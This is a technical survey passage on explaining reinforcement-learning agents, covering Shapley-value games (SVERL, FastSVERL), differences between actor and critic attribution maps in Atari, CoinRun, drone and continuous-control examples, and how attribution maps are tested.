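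The prediction game needs a value estimate, so the analyst has to train one first for REINFORCE and GRPO agents. For DDPG and SAC, the analyst can attribute the critic's Q value, because the same construction works for Q, as Beechey and colleagues note.

### The road-sign example

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the games with a self-driving vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. The vehicle turns right and reaches a second junction, where the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles. It turns left and arrives.

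Each turn gives a reward of −1, reaching the destination adds 10, and rewards are not discounted. The return is therefore 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A left turn at the first junction would also have led to the destination, by an equally long route. A right turn at the second junction leaves the map and ends the episode.

The vehicle spends half its time steps at each junction. With neither feature, its average probability of turning right is 0.5. At the first junction, either the direction or the distance alone identifies the place, which raises the probability to 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25 for "turn right". Both score 0 for the return, because the return is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns.

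At the second junction the turn does matter, and the scores depend on what the vehicle does when it sees only part of the sign. If it uses only the direction and turns at random when that is hidden, a random turn returns 9 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 4. Seeing the direction raises the return to 9 and seeing the distance adds nothing, so direction scores 5 and distance 0. If the vehicle can use either feature, it reaches 9 with whichever it sees first, so the two share the gain equally and each scores 2.5.

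| Score for (direction, distance) | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken, either feature is enough | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Return, vehicle uses only direction | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Return, either feature is enough | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The predicted return averages 8.5 over the two junctions. Recognising the first junction lowers it to 8, so the two features share a score of −0.5. The "10 miles" on the first sign therefore scores positive for turning right, zero for the return, and negative for the predicted return.

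A feature can also have a negative score in the outcome game. Beechey and colleagues describe a small grid in which the agent should move north from every cell except one, where north is blocked and it must go east. A neighbouring cell has the same y-coordinate, so an agent there that is given only y goes north less often than one given neither coordinate, and its return is 6.5 instead of 6.83. The y-coordinate scores −0.17 in that cell. In the cell where north is blocked, an agent given neither coordinate moves east only one time in seven and loses 1 for each failed attempt. Its return is 0, compared with 6 for an agent given both coordinates, and the x- and y-coordinates score 4 and 2.

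Beechey and colleagues prove that behaviour scores always average to zero over the states that an agent visits, so averaging them over an episode cannot summarise the agent. For example, direction has a score of +0.25 for "turn right" at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Prediction scores also average to zero. Outcome scores need not, which makes them a possible starting point for measuring importance over a whole policy.

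### Two ways to treat an unknown feature

By default, SVERL uses the conditional treatment, in which the replacement values must fit the known features. The marginal treatment draws them at random from visited states.

Suppose the vehicle's network uses only the direction. Under the marginal treatment, knowing "10 miles" leaves the direction random, so the probability of turning right stays at 0.5. Direction therefore scores 0.5 for "turn right" at the first junction, and distance scores 0. The conditional treatment gives each feature 0.25 because the two readings always occur together.

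The conditional treatment would also give 0.25 each if the network used only the distance. This is because the conditional scores depend only on the turns made at the two signs the vehicle meets, and both networks make the same turns there. The scores describe which information is associated with the agent's choices, but cannot show which input the network uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) and Janzing and colleagues (2020), whom Beechey and colleagues cite, prefer the marginal treatment because it always gives zero to an unused feature.

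Beechey and colleagues reply that the marginal treatment evaluates the network on impossible states. To score the distance, the analyst must test what the vehicle does at a sign that points right and reads 2 miles, although no such sign exists. Training has not shaped the network's response to such a sign, so they regard the resulting change in behaviour as uninterpretable. They add that neural networks tend to use every feature at least slightly, so the guarantee for unused features rarely applies.

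The first argument is strong, but the second doesn't address much of the disagreement. If a network gives the distance a tiny weight, the marginal score will usually be close to zero, while the conditional score can still be half the total. An analyst who wants to know what the network computes therefore has reason to use the marginal score and accept some impossible inputs, while one who wants to know what information is enough to reproduce the agent's behaviour should use the conditional score.

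The conditional treatment also needs enough data to find matching states. If the sensor readings are real numbers and no reading repeats exactly in the agent's recorded experience, any single feature identifies the state. Every non-empty set then has the same v(C), and by symmetry all features receive equal scores. To get useful scores, the analyst must group similar readings or train a model of how the features vary together.

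### Continuous actions

For continuous actions, the behaviour game divides the mean of the policy's Gaussian among the features. The characteristic function averages the mean action over matching states, and the scores sum to the mean action in this state minus its average over all visited states. Scores have the same unit as the action, so a pendulum's angular velocity might contribute +0.3 units of torque.

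This game assumes the Gaussian's spread is fixed. A SAC actor usually varies its spread from state to state, and a feature that affects only the spread would score zero. The analyst can detect such a feature with a second game that divides the spread among the features.

Averaging actions can also produce an action that the agent never takes. If a car steers 30 degrees left in half of the matching states and 30 degrees right in the other half, the average is straight ahead. This does little harm in the behaviour game, where the average is only a reference point. In an outcome game built on it, the car would hit the obstacle it was steering around, and the features that prevent this would get too much credit. Beechey and colleagues suggest this extension but leave the details to later work and give no worked example with continuous actions.

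### Do attributions of value explain behaviour?

Researchers working on power grids and traffic lights had already applied Shapley values to agents' value functions using SHAP, a software package that relies on the marginal treatment. Beechey and colleagues object that this approach is a version of the prediction game rather than the behaviour or outcome game.

The evidence is a position in Tic-Tac-Toe where an optimal agent, facing an opponent that also plays perfectly, must block a line or lose. In the outcome game, the opponent's two marks get the highest scores, as expected. In the prediction game, every square scores zero because all games between these players end in a draw, which makes V equal to 0 in every state.

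The example shows that attributions of V can miss a feature that the choice depends on. It is an extreme case, though, because V is constant, and it applies less to Q values. If a loss counts as −1, Q is 0 for the blocking move and −1 for every other move. The gap between two of these Q values varies across the game, so attributing the gap could identify the opponent's marks.

Mastermind, a code-breaking game, is a less extreme test. The agent must find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets a large positive score for the agent's next guess and for its return, because it rules out some codes. It gets a large negative score for the predicted return, because a clue of 0 would have left only BB. Someone who used the score for predicted return to explain the agent's behaviour would conclude that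 the clue counted against the guess.

In a dice game, however, attributions of the predicted return match the agent's behaviour. The agent may re-roll either of two dice, both or neither, and earns a reward if the dice sum to at least 10 when the episode ends. Its best policy is to keep every 5 and 6. In every state, a die's score for the predicted return is negative exactly when the agent re-rolls that die. With a 3 and a 6, for example, the scores are −0.22 and +0.23.

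Given this objection, an analyst cannot assume that the two explanations agree. They may agree in a particular task, but the only way to find out is to compute both.

Beechey and colleagues also criticise some earlier explanations of policies for averaging the chosen action, which is meaningless when actions are discrete. If left, right and stay have the codes 0, 1 and 2, an agent that goes left half the time and stays half the time has an average action of 1, which is "right". Averaging the probability of each action avoids this problem.

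People can also misinterpret Shapley values from a correctly defined game. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the scores of a taxi's x- and y-coordinates, yet their interpretation of the swapped scores seemed to make sense. They later traced the mistake to considering only some of the feature combinations used to calculate a Shapley value.

### The cost, and how FastSVERL reduces it

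An exact explanation takes on the order of 2ⁿ × |S| calculations, where n is the number of features and |S| the number of states. There are 2ⁿ sets of features, and each v(C) is an average over states. The smallest version of Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, needs about 13,600 calculations. A version with 15 features and over 100,000 states needs more than 3 billion. If each of the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent were treated as a feature, the number of sets would have 8,497 digits.

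Randomly sampling the orders reduces the work, but the analyst has to start again for every new state and whenever the policy changes. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train neural networks to output the scores, a method they call FastSVERL.

The first network learns the characteristic function. Its input is a state in which a special value, one that never occurs in real states, replaces the unknown features. For the behaviour game, training minimises the squared error

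| π(a|s) − π̂(a|s, C) |²

averaged over visited states, actions and random sets C. The network can't predict π exactly from partial input, because several states look the same. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is v(C).

The second network outputs one score φ̂ᵢ per feature. It minimises

| v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ |²

where the sum covers the features in C. Training uses sets that are nearly empty or nearly full more often than sets of middling size, in proportion to weights derived from the Shapley formula. A final step spreads any leftover amount equally over the features, so that the scores satisfy efficiency.

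We can check this on the first junction. Knowing either the direction or the distance alone raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so the best φ̂ for each is 0.5. These sum to 1, but the total to divide is 0.5. Subtracting half the excess from each leaves 0.25, which is the correct value for both.

The outcome game is harder because each combination of a state and a set of features defines a different policy, and each policy's return has to be estimated. Beechey and Şimşek train a single value network that takes the state being explained and the feature set C as extra inputs. The network can learn from new episodes of the altered policies or from transitions that the agent stored during training. It learned faster from the stored transitions in the smallest Mastermind game, but using them works only if they cover the states that the altered policies would visit.

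In that game, where exact values were available for comparison, all the models reached a mean squared error below 0.01 over 20 runs. For a probability, this means a typical error below 0.1, which is small compared with a score of 1, but not compared with the scores of 0.25 in the road-sign example. Errors in the first network also carried over to the second.

They then trained the behaviour networks on larger versions of the game, with codes of four letters from a three-letter alphabet.

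| Guesses allowed | Features | States (at least) | Updates, first network | Updates, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 6 | 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

Training effort barely changes as the number of states grows by a factor of more than 6,000. But nobody can compute the exact scores for games of this size, so the results show that training stabilises but can't confirm that the scores are right. In the outcome game, the second network's final loss rose from 0.16 with four guesses to 0.76 with six. The rise does not prove that the scores got worse, because some loss is unavoidable when features interact and a sum of separate scores can't reproduce every v(C). Beechey and Şimşek have not proved that the outcome model converges or tested whether the explanations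 help people.

#### Old data and changing policies

FastSVERL normally learns from states that the current policy visits. If the agent can no longer act in its environment, the only data may come from earlier versions of the policy, which visited different states. Beechey and Şimşek weight each stored step by the recorded action's probability under the final policy divided by its probability under the earlier policy.

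These weights reduced the error in the smallest Mastermind game, though it was still higher than with fresh data. In a small gridworld, the weights helped only after the researchers normalised them within each batch. Without normalisation, they did worse than no weights.

The reason for the improvement is unclear. The weights compare action probabilities, but the problem is that old policies visited some states too often and others too rarely. In any given state, the ratio of these probabilities averages 1 over the earlier policy's actions, as long as that policy sometimes took every action the final policy takes. So on average, the unnormalised weights don't change each state's influence on training and only add noise.

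Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation networks alongside a DQN that was still learning. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error jumped when the agent's performance rose sharply. With 10 or 50, it stayed fairly low throughout. A developer could therefore watch the attributions change during training, but this would require many extra updates.

#### Skipping the first network

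A faster variant drops the first network from the behaviour and prediction games. Each time training needs v(C), it picks a random visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. Single draws are noisy, but their average is v(C), so the best scores stay the same. In the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values. It saved very little time in the outcome game, where estimating returns takes most of the time. Matching states are also difficult to find in the stored data when feature values are continuous.

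### Other players and other outcomes

Two recent methods still treat the features as players and divide the policy's output among them. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses the scores to interpret a policy as a whole, and *ReShap* (2026) applies them in settings with many features and actions. Both adopt the conditional treatment and also define a game for deterministic policies that output an action instead of probabilities. If those actions are discrete codes, the criticism that averaging the codes for "left" and "stay" can give "right" applies here too.

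The outcome can also be the policy's entropy. At both junctions in the road-sign example, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, when the vehicle knows neither feature, and 0 when it knows at least one. Direction and distance therefore each have a Shapley value of about −0.35 at both junctions, even though the vehicle turns right at one and left at the other.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy in a game whose players are whole agents. The goal is to measure how much each agent helps its teammates when no reward or value estimate is available. The method processes the agents' simultaneous actions one at a time, in a random order. After each action, it measures how the policies of the agents still to act have changed. An agent's score is the average change after its action,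 taken over time steps and over all orders in which it does not come last.

One characteristic function measures whether the teammates' policies have become more certain. For example, when one agent steps on a key that opens a lock, its teammate may become more certain of taking the newly opened path. The first agent gets credit for this even if the teammate had already committed to another move. Another characteristic function swaps two agents' positions and checks whether they would prefer similar actions.

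The calculation uses only the actors and the sequence of states, but for n agents it takes about n times as long as an ordinary Shapley calculation. A teammate can also become more certain of a poor action, so more certainty is not always better. Selmonaj and colleagues find that some helpful behaviour makes teammates more decisive, while other helpful behaviour preserves their options. The score therefore measures one agent's influence on another, but does not show which parts of an observation either agent used.

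## What do the actor's and the critic's attributions each show?

An actor-critic agent produces a policy and a value estimate from the same observation, so an analyst can draw two attribution maps for every frame. Because the actor's map shows which features affect the choice of action and the critic's shows which affect the predicted return, the two maps can differ even when both are correct.

### Two correct maps with nothing in common

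*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an inspection task in which the actor's and the critic's attribution maps barely overlap. Parts move along an assembly line, and the agent accepts or rejects them one at a time. It sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part under inspection. A correct decision earns more reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode early.

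Suppose a correct decision earns 1, rewards are not discounted, and the agent never makes a mistake. With five parts left to inspect, V is 5. If we replace a good part at the inspection point with a defective one, the agent rejects it instead of accepting it, but still earns 1, so V stays at 5. If we remove two of the waiting parts, V falls to 3, but the decision about the current part stays the same. The actor's map should therefore highlight the current part and the specifications, while the critic's map should highlight the length of the queue.

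Many features matter to both the actor's and the critic's outputs. For example, the monster in the gradient maps from *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* is both a target and a source of reward.

A feature can also affect the forecast because the agent never learned how to respond to it. A dueling DQN has no separate actor, but its value stream estimates state value, as a critic does. Rosynski and colleagues trained one on Seaquest, where the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent never learned to surface, yet its value stream highlighted the oxygen bar more than its advantage stream did. The researchers suggest that the network had linked a low bar to the end of the episode without learning what to do about it. This is a useful clue for a developer that the agent can detect the problem but its policy doesn't use the information. However, the attribution maps were noisy,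 and the difference between the two streams was small.

### Shared and separate networks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent. Some developers give the actor and the critic separate networks, while others use one shared trunk with a separate output head for each.

In a shared network, the actor's and critic's maps can differ only because of the heads. The A3C agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied share everything except the last layer, which computes the logits and V as different weighted sums of the same 256 numbers. Suppose there were only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, with V = h₁ + h₂ and a logit difference of h₁ − h₂. A feature that raises both numbers by 1 would raise V by 2 and leave the logit difference unchanged, while a feature that raises h₁ by 1 and lowers h₂ by 1 would raise the logit difference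 by 2 and leave V unchanged. An attribution that stops at the shared layer would detect both features but could not show which output each one affects.

When the actor and the critic have separate networks, each can learn its own representation of the observation. Garcin and colleagues measured how this changes the information in those representations. The table gives their results for a PPO agent trained on Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. Each figure is the change compared with a shared representation.

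| Information in the representation | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The assembly line helps explain the last row. The actor needs only two internal codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and the current code does not help predict the next one. The critic has to forecast what comes later, so it benefits from information about how states follow each other. The first row suggests that a separate critic's map may highlight scenery that identifies a particular training level. That scenery would explain the critic's forecast on that level but not on new ones.

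These figures describe what information the representations contain, not which pixels the outputs depend on. They make it plausible that the two maps will differ but do not measure the difference. The actor's representation also contains more information about value after the separation, even though the actor outputs actions.

After training, the actor usually chooses actions without the critic. The critic's map then explains a predicted return that no longer affects behaviour, unless the developer uses V for something else, such as raising an alarm when the prediction drops.

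Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic affects how the actor's policy changes during training, and therefore what data the agent collects. But the actor learned from many successive versions of the critic, and the saved critic is only the last of these. The saved critic's attribution map is therefore indirect evidence of why the policy turned out as it did.

### Actor and critic maps in Atari games

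Greydanus and colleagues applied their blurring method to both outputs of their A3C agents and drew the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red over the same frames. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted the agent's next target while the critic's map still covered an alien that the agent had just destroyed. By the time the agent shot at the new target, the critic's map highlighted it too. This order fits the two roles, because the agent has to choose a target before it can aim, while the reward for hitting the target becomes more predictable as the shot gets closer.

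In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so the ball gets behind the bricks and scores quickly. In a trained agent, the actor's map covered the ball and the paddle, while the critic's map covered the upper left corner, where the tunnel forms. The critic's map was nearly blank at one moment, covered the far left of the wall 20 frames later, and stayed there for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game.

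Rosynski and colleagues found a similar division in their dueling DQN for Breakout, using guided backpropagation. The value stream's map highlighted the part of the wall where the ball was about to break through, and the advantage stream's map put slightly more weight on the agent's paddle. The pattern appeared with two attribution methods and two kinds of agent, although both groups judged their maps by eye.

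The claim that the actor's map changed before the critic's is uncertain because the two maps measure different quantities, and their brightness depends on how Greydanus and colleagues scaled each colour. A critic map that looks blank may only be faint. The researchers watched videos of three 2,000-frame episodes and did not report how often the actor's map changed first. A fairer test would record when each map's score for an alien first reached half of its own peak, and repeat this for many aliens.

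*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) applied the same kind of blurring to an agent with built-in attention, a mechanism that selects parts of the image for further processing. The study measured changes in the action probabilities instead of the logits. The actor's map followed the path the agent was about to take, while the critic's map extended along longer paths it might take later. The agent had several attention heads, each making its own selection. One mainly affected the policy and another mainly affected the value.

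Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built separate masks into the policy and value branches of an A3C network. Each mask assigns every part of the image a number between 0 and 1, and the branch multiplies its feature maps by these numbers. In Seaquest, the policy mask covered the oxygen gauge when oxygen was low and the agent headed for the surface, and stopped covering it once the tank was full. The value mask covered the whole gauge at first, then shrank as the oxygen ran down and V fell. This fits the difference between the outputs, because the gauge affects the expected return throughout but matters to the choice of action mainly when the agent has to decide whether to surface.

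However, a mask only shows how much of the signal from each place passes to the next layer. It is not an attribution, because a place with a mask value of 1 contributes nothing if the later weights remove its signal. Finding the gauge's effect on the policy would require a separate test, such as changing the gauge and measuring the change in the logits.

### The critic that valued the wall

The clearest example of an actor and a critic disagreeing comes from an agent that learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent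 generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The agent's movements show that the actor does not pursue the coin, but they do not show what the critic has learned. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared V with and without a visible coin, using 950 images from different stages of the levels. V was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This comparison is a form of perturbation attribution averaged over the images, with the coin as the feature and V as the attributed quantity.

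They also drew gradient maps of V to find out what made the end of a level valuable. They averaged each pixel's gradient over the colour channels, divided each map by its largest absolute value, and blurred the result. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and sometimes enemies and buzzsaws as well. The signs were hard to interpret because a dangerous buzzsaw sometimes had a positive gradient, so they used only the gradients' size. They caution that the maps show only that the wall appears to matter more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

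Finally, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. V peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, at the coin's usual location. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall. They argue that if the actor had matched the critic, the agent would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

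The stronger evidence of a mismatch is that the agent kept moving right after V had dropped and no coin had appeared. Passing through the wall is not strong evidence by itself, because V is a forecast that often peaks just before a reward arrives, so even a perfect agent leaves its highest-valued state to collect the reward. In training, moving right from the wall led to the coin.

Comparing V with and without the coin revealed an error in the critic that nobody could have found by watching the agent. The gradient maps suggested which object at the end of the level the critic had learned to value instead. The comparison is stronger evidence because it removed the coin and covered 950 images, although an average could hide cases where the coin raised V and others where it lowered V.

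The experiment also shows why an analyst shouldn't use the critic's map to explain actions. From that map, an analyst would expect the agent to head for the wall and stop there, but it never stopped. Langosco and colleagues did not publish maps of the actor, so their only evidence about it is the agent's behaviour. Removing the wall from the image and measuring how the differences between the actor's logits change would show whether the actor uses the wall at all. Finding that the shared convolutional network detects the wall would not settle this, because the critic may be the only one of the two that uses that information.

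### When the critic takes the action as an input

A DDPG or SAC critic takes both the state and the action as inputs, so a feature can affect its output in two ways. It can change Q directly, and it can change the action that the actor passes to the critic. If μ(s) is the actor's action, the chain rule gives the total effect of a small change in the state:

dQ(s, μ(s))/ds = ∂Q/∂s + (∂Q/∂a)(∂μ/∂s)

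The first term is the effect of the state on Q with the action held fixed. The second is the effect of the action on Q multiplied by the effect of the state on the action. DDPG trains the actor to choose the action with the highest Q. At the top of a smooth curve, ∂Q/∂a = 0, so the second term vanishes even if the action depends strongly on the state. Economists call this the envelope theorem.

Suppose a self-driving car observes x, the length of clear road ahead, and y, the sharpness of the next bend. Its action a is the steering angle, and its critic has learned

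Q = 5x − (a − 2y)²

The best steering angle is 2y, so a fully trained actor outputs μ = 2y. The derivatives of the critic are

∂Q/∂x = 5, ∂Q/∂y = 4(a − 2y), ∂Q/∂a = −2(a − 2y)

At a = 2y, the last two are zero, so the critic's gradient attributes the predicted return entirely to the clear road. The actor's gradient is 0 for x and 2 for y, so it attributes the steering entirely to the bend. Both attributions are correct. Because the car steers correctly around every bend, its predicted return depends only on the clear road, while its steering depends only on the bend.

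We can also derive the actor's gradient from the critic. Because ∂Q/∂a stays at zero as the state changes, its own total derivative must be zero:

∂²Q/∂a∂s + (∂²Q/∂a²)(∂μ/∂s) = 0

With a single action, this gives ∂μ/∂s = −(∂²Q/∂a∂s)/(∂²Q/∂a²), which is −4/(−2) = 2 for the bend and 0 for the clear road. On a plot of Q against the action, the critic's gradient measures how much a feature raises or lowers the curve, while the actor's gradient measures how far the feature moves the peak sideways. This is the continuous version of the difference between V and the advantage.

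Larger changes give different results, because the action may no longer be at the peak. Suppose x = 1 and y = 1, so the car steers at an angle of 2 and Q = 5. The table shows what happens when we replace one feature with 0.

| What we measure | Replace x | Replace y |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the steering angle | 0 | 2 |
| Drop in Q, with the steering held at 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Drop in Q, with the actor choosing again | 5 | 0 |
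| Drop in Q, with only the actor's input changed | 0 | 4 |

In the second row, the bend scores 4 because the car would steer for a bend that isn't there. In the third row, it scores 0 because the actor's input shows a straight road and the actor steers straight. An analyst who perturbs the critic's input therefore has to state whether the actor's action was recomputed.

The last row measures what the agent would lose if the actor could not see a feature that is present. It resembles the Shapley outcome game from *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, except that the critic replaces the environment and the agent makes only one uninformed decision. It works only if the critic is accurate for actions that the agent rarely takes.

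In practice, actors only approximately maximise their critics, so the second term of the total derivative is rarely exactly zero. An analyst can compute the critic's gradient with the action fixed, then again with the gradient also flowing through the actor. A large difference between the two means the actor has not reached the critic's peak in that state. A SAC actor also maximises an entropy bonus over a spread of actions, so its mean action may not be at the peak even after perfect training. In A3C and PPO, the critic estimates V from the state alone, so there is no action to hold fixed.

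### Several commands at once

Many robots need several commands at every time step, such as a speed and a turning rate, so the actor outputs a list of numbers, and each number needs its own attribution. With three commands and ten sensor readings, the gradient is a table with three rows and ten columns. The Shapley behaviour game likewise divides the mean of each command separately.

If we add the rows together to get one score per sensor, the score depends on the units of the commands. Suppose that removing a sensor reading changes a drone's speed by 1 metre per second and its turning rate by 10 degrees per second. If we square the changes and add them, the turn contributes 100 and the speed contributes 1. If we measure the turn in radians, it contributes 0.03. Dividing each change by the command's full range removes the dependence on units but treats the full ranges of all commands as equally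 important. Alternatively, we can pass the changed commands to the critic, as in the last row of the table above, and measure their joint effect as a loss of predicted return.

A single command may also not correspond to anything a person would ask about. For example, a robot with two driven wheels turns when their speeds differ. A feature that raises both speeds equally gets a positive score for each wheel, but it makes the robot faster without turning it. To explain a turn, the analyst should attribute the difference between the wheel speeds.

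#### Spread

A PPO or SAC actor for continuous actions outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each command. The Gaussian log-density is a poor choice for attribution, even though it seems a natural counterpart to the log-probability of a discrete action. Its derivative with respect to the mean at action a is (a − μ)/σ², which is zero when the agent takes the mean action, so a gradient map at that action would miss every feature that affects only the mean. For a randomly drawn action, the sign of the derivative depends on whether the action is above or below the mean.

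Attributing the mean avoids this problem. A second attribution can cover the spread, as in the Shapley games, but it is useful only if the agent samples its actions. After training, developers often have the agent take the mean action instead, so the spread has no effect on behaviour. Many PPO implementations also learn a single spread for all states, so no feature can affect it.

#### Squashing

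Motors have limits, so many actors pass their raw output u through tanh, which keeps the command, tanh(u), between −1 and 1. The derivative of tanh(u) is 1 − tanh²(u). It equals 1 when the command is 0 but only 0.02 when the command is 0.99, so an actor has very small gradients when its command is close to either limit. A softmax policy's gradients shrink in the same way when one action has a probability near 1.

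Squashing can shrink larger changes too. If removing a feature lowers u by 1, the command may fall from 0.46 to −0.46 or only from 0.99 to 0.93, depending on where u started. Attributing the squashed command shows how the feature affects the motor, while attributing u also reveals features that push strongly towards a command already close to its limit.

The effect is easier to miss if the software cuts off commands that exceed the limit. If the limit is 1 and a feature raises the actor's raw output from 1.5 to 1.7, the feature gets a positive score for that output, but the motor receives a command of 1 either way.

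### A drone with three commands

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) explains a drone controller trained in a simulator with TD3, an improved version of DDPG. The controller receives a depth image, which records how far away things are, and six numbers describing the drone's motion and its position relative to the goal. It outputs a forward speed, a climb speed and a turning rate.

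They calculated approximate Shapley values for each command with Deep SHAP, a fast method that passes contributions back through the network and measures them against a single reference input. The reference input represented a drone that had just taken off, 70 metres from the goal and facing it, with no obstacles in view. For this input, the controller commands a forward speed of 3.71 metres per second, almost no climb, and a turn of 4.15 degrees per second. The scores for each command account for the difference between that command and its reference value.

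The three commands had different explanations at the same moment. At step 53 of one flight, as the drone approached a large stone, the controller commanded it to slow down, climb and turn right. The most important image feature for slowing down responded to the left and right edges of the stone. The one for climbing responded to the stone and some of the ground, and the one for turning right responded to the stone's right edge and the free space beside it. A single map for the whole action would have merged these three explanations.

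The choice of reference also affects how the explanations read. At the first step of the flight, the generated explanation is that the drone should "slow down" because it is not facing the goal, even though it has only just taken off. "Slow down" here means that the commanded speed is below the reference speed of 3.71 metres per second, not below the drone's current speed.

He and colleagues also combined the scores from 20 flights, or 2,858 time steps. The angle to the goal was the most important feature for turning, and image features were for forward speed. The ranking for climb speed is uncertain, because they put image features first in the main text but the distance to the goal first in a caption. They also plotted each feature's value against its score and found that the angle's score for turning rose with the angle, as one would expect from a controller that steers towards its goal.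 *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) uses the same kind of plot to check whether a controller for industrial compressed air responds to its inputs in physically plausible ways.

The drone study applies feature attribution only to the actor. The controller reached its goal in about 75 per cent of test flights, so it would be useful to know whether the critic's predicted return falls before a crash and which features lower it. TD3 trains two critics, so an analyst would have to say which one the attribution explains.

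An algorithm can also use attributions during training. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces RSA2C, a continuous-control algorithm that uses Shapley scores to weight features when it measures how similar two states are. This similarity measure affects the updates to both the actor and the critic that estimates advantages. The scores therefore influence the policy they describe, so a high score may partly reflect the weight the algorithm gave the feature earlier in training.

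### Many actions are not many commands

*ReShap* applies Shapley values to agents that choose one discrete action at a time, although it calls these settings multi-action. The agents choose from 9 actions in Ms. Pac-Man, 18 in RoadRunner and 4 in LunarLander, where they can fire the left, main or right engine or do nothing. LunarLander's actions are discrete even though the paper describes it as a continuous-control environment; most of its observations are continuous. The attributions therefore do not show how to handle several continuous commands.

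The study shows what happens when a method treats discrete actions as continuous. As well as computing Shapley scores, the researchers trained simple models to imitate each agent. One was a linear regression that predicted the action's code number and rounded it to the nearest valid code. In RoadRunner, this model earned a return close to zero, while decision trees earned 98.9 per cent of the DQN agent's return and 102.7 per cent of the PPO agent's. In LunarLander, the linear model that imitated PPO crashed the lander and earned −258.1 per cent of the agent's return. A logistic regression, which gives each action its own score, earned 99.1 per cent.

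Attributing the code number has the same flaw, so for discrete actions the analyst should attribute each action's probability or the difference between two logits.

The simple models learned from the agents' states and actions, so the imitation results do not test the Shapley scores. The researchers used the scores only to describe which features mattered. In LunarLander, the scores ranked vertical speed first for all three algorithms, which makes sense because the task requires a soft landing.

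In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a close relative of A3C, took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and its Shapley scores were close to zero. The same happened in RoadRunner. Near-zero scores are correct for the actor, because no feature changed what the agent did. The agent's critic could still produce a detailed attribution map, since the number of pellets near Ms. Pac-Man affects the return even if the agent always pushes the joystick in the same direction.

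## How are attributions tested, and what have the tests found?

An attribution map can be tested for whether it depends on what the network has learned, whether it correctly predicts how changing the input affects the agent's output, and whether it helps a person understand the agent. The first test is needed because some methods produce similar maps from an untrained network. Passing one test is weak evidence that a map would pass the others. For example, a map that highlighted every moving object on the screen might convince most viewers, whatever the agent had learned.

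### How often researchers tested their maps

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims. In all 46, the highlighted areas were taken to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they were also used to explain what it did. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

Annasamy and Sycara (2019) made two of those three. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent kept to its usual path and did not eat the pellet. They also inverted the triangle of enemy ships in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had learned to do, and failed to clear them.

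Some of the other claims are hard to test. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that the agent had not "misunderstood". Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

### Randomising the weights

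In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of attribution maps for image classifiers. The analyst replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, draws a new map and compares it with the original. The analyst then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on to the input. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. Some gradient and relevance-propagation methods failed this test.

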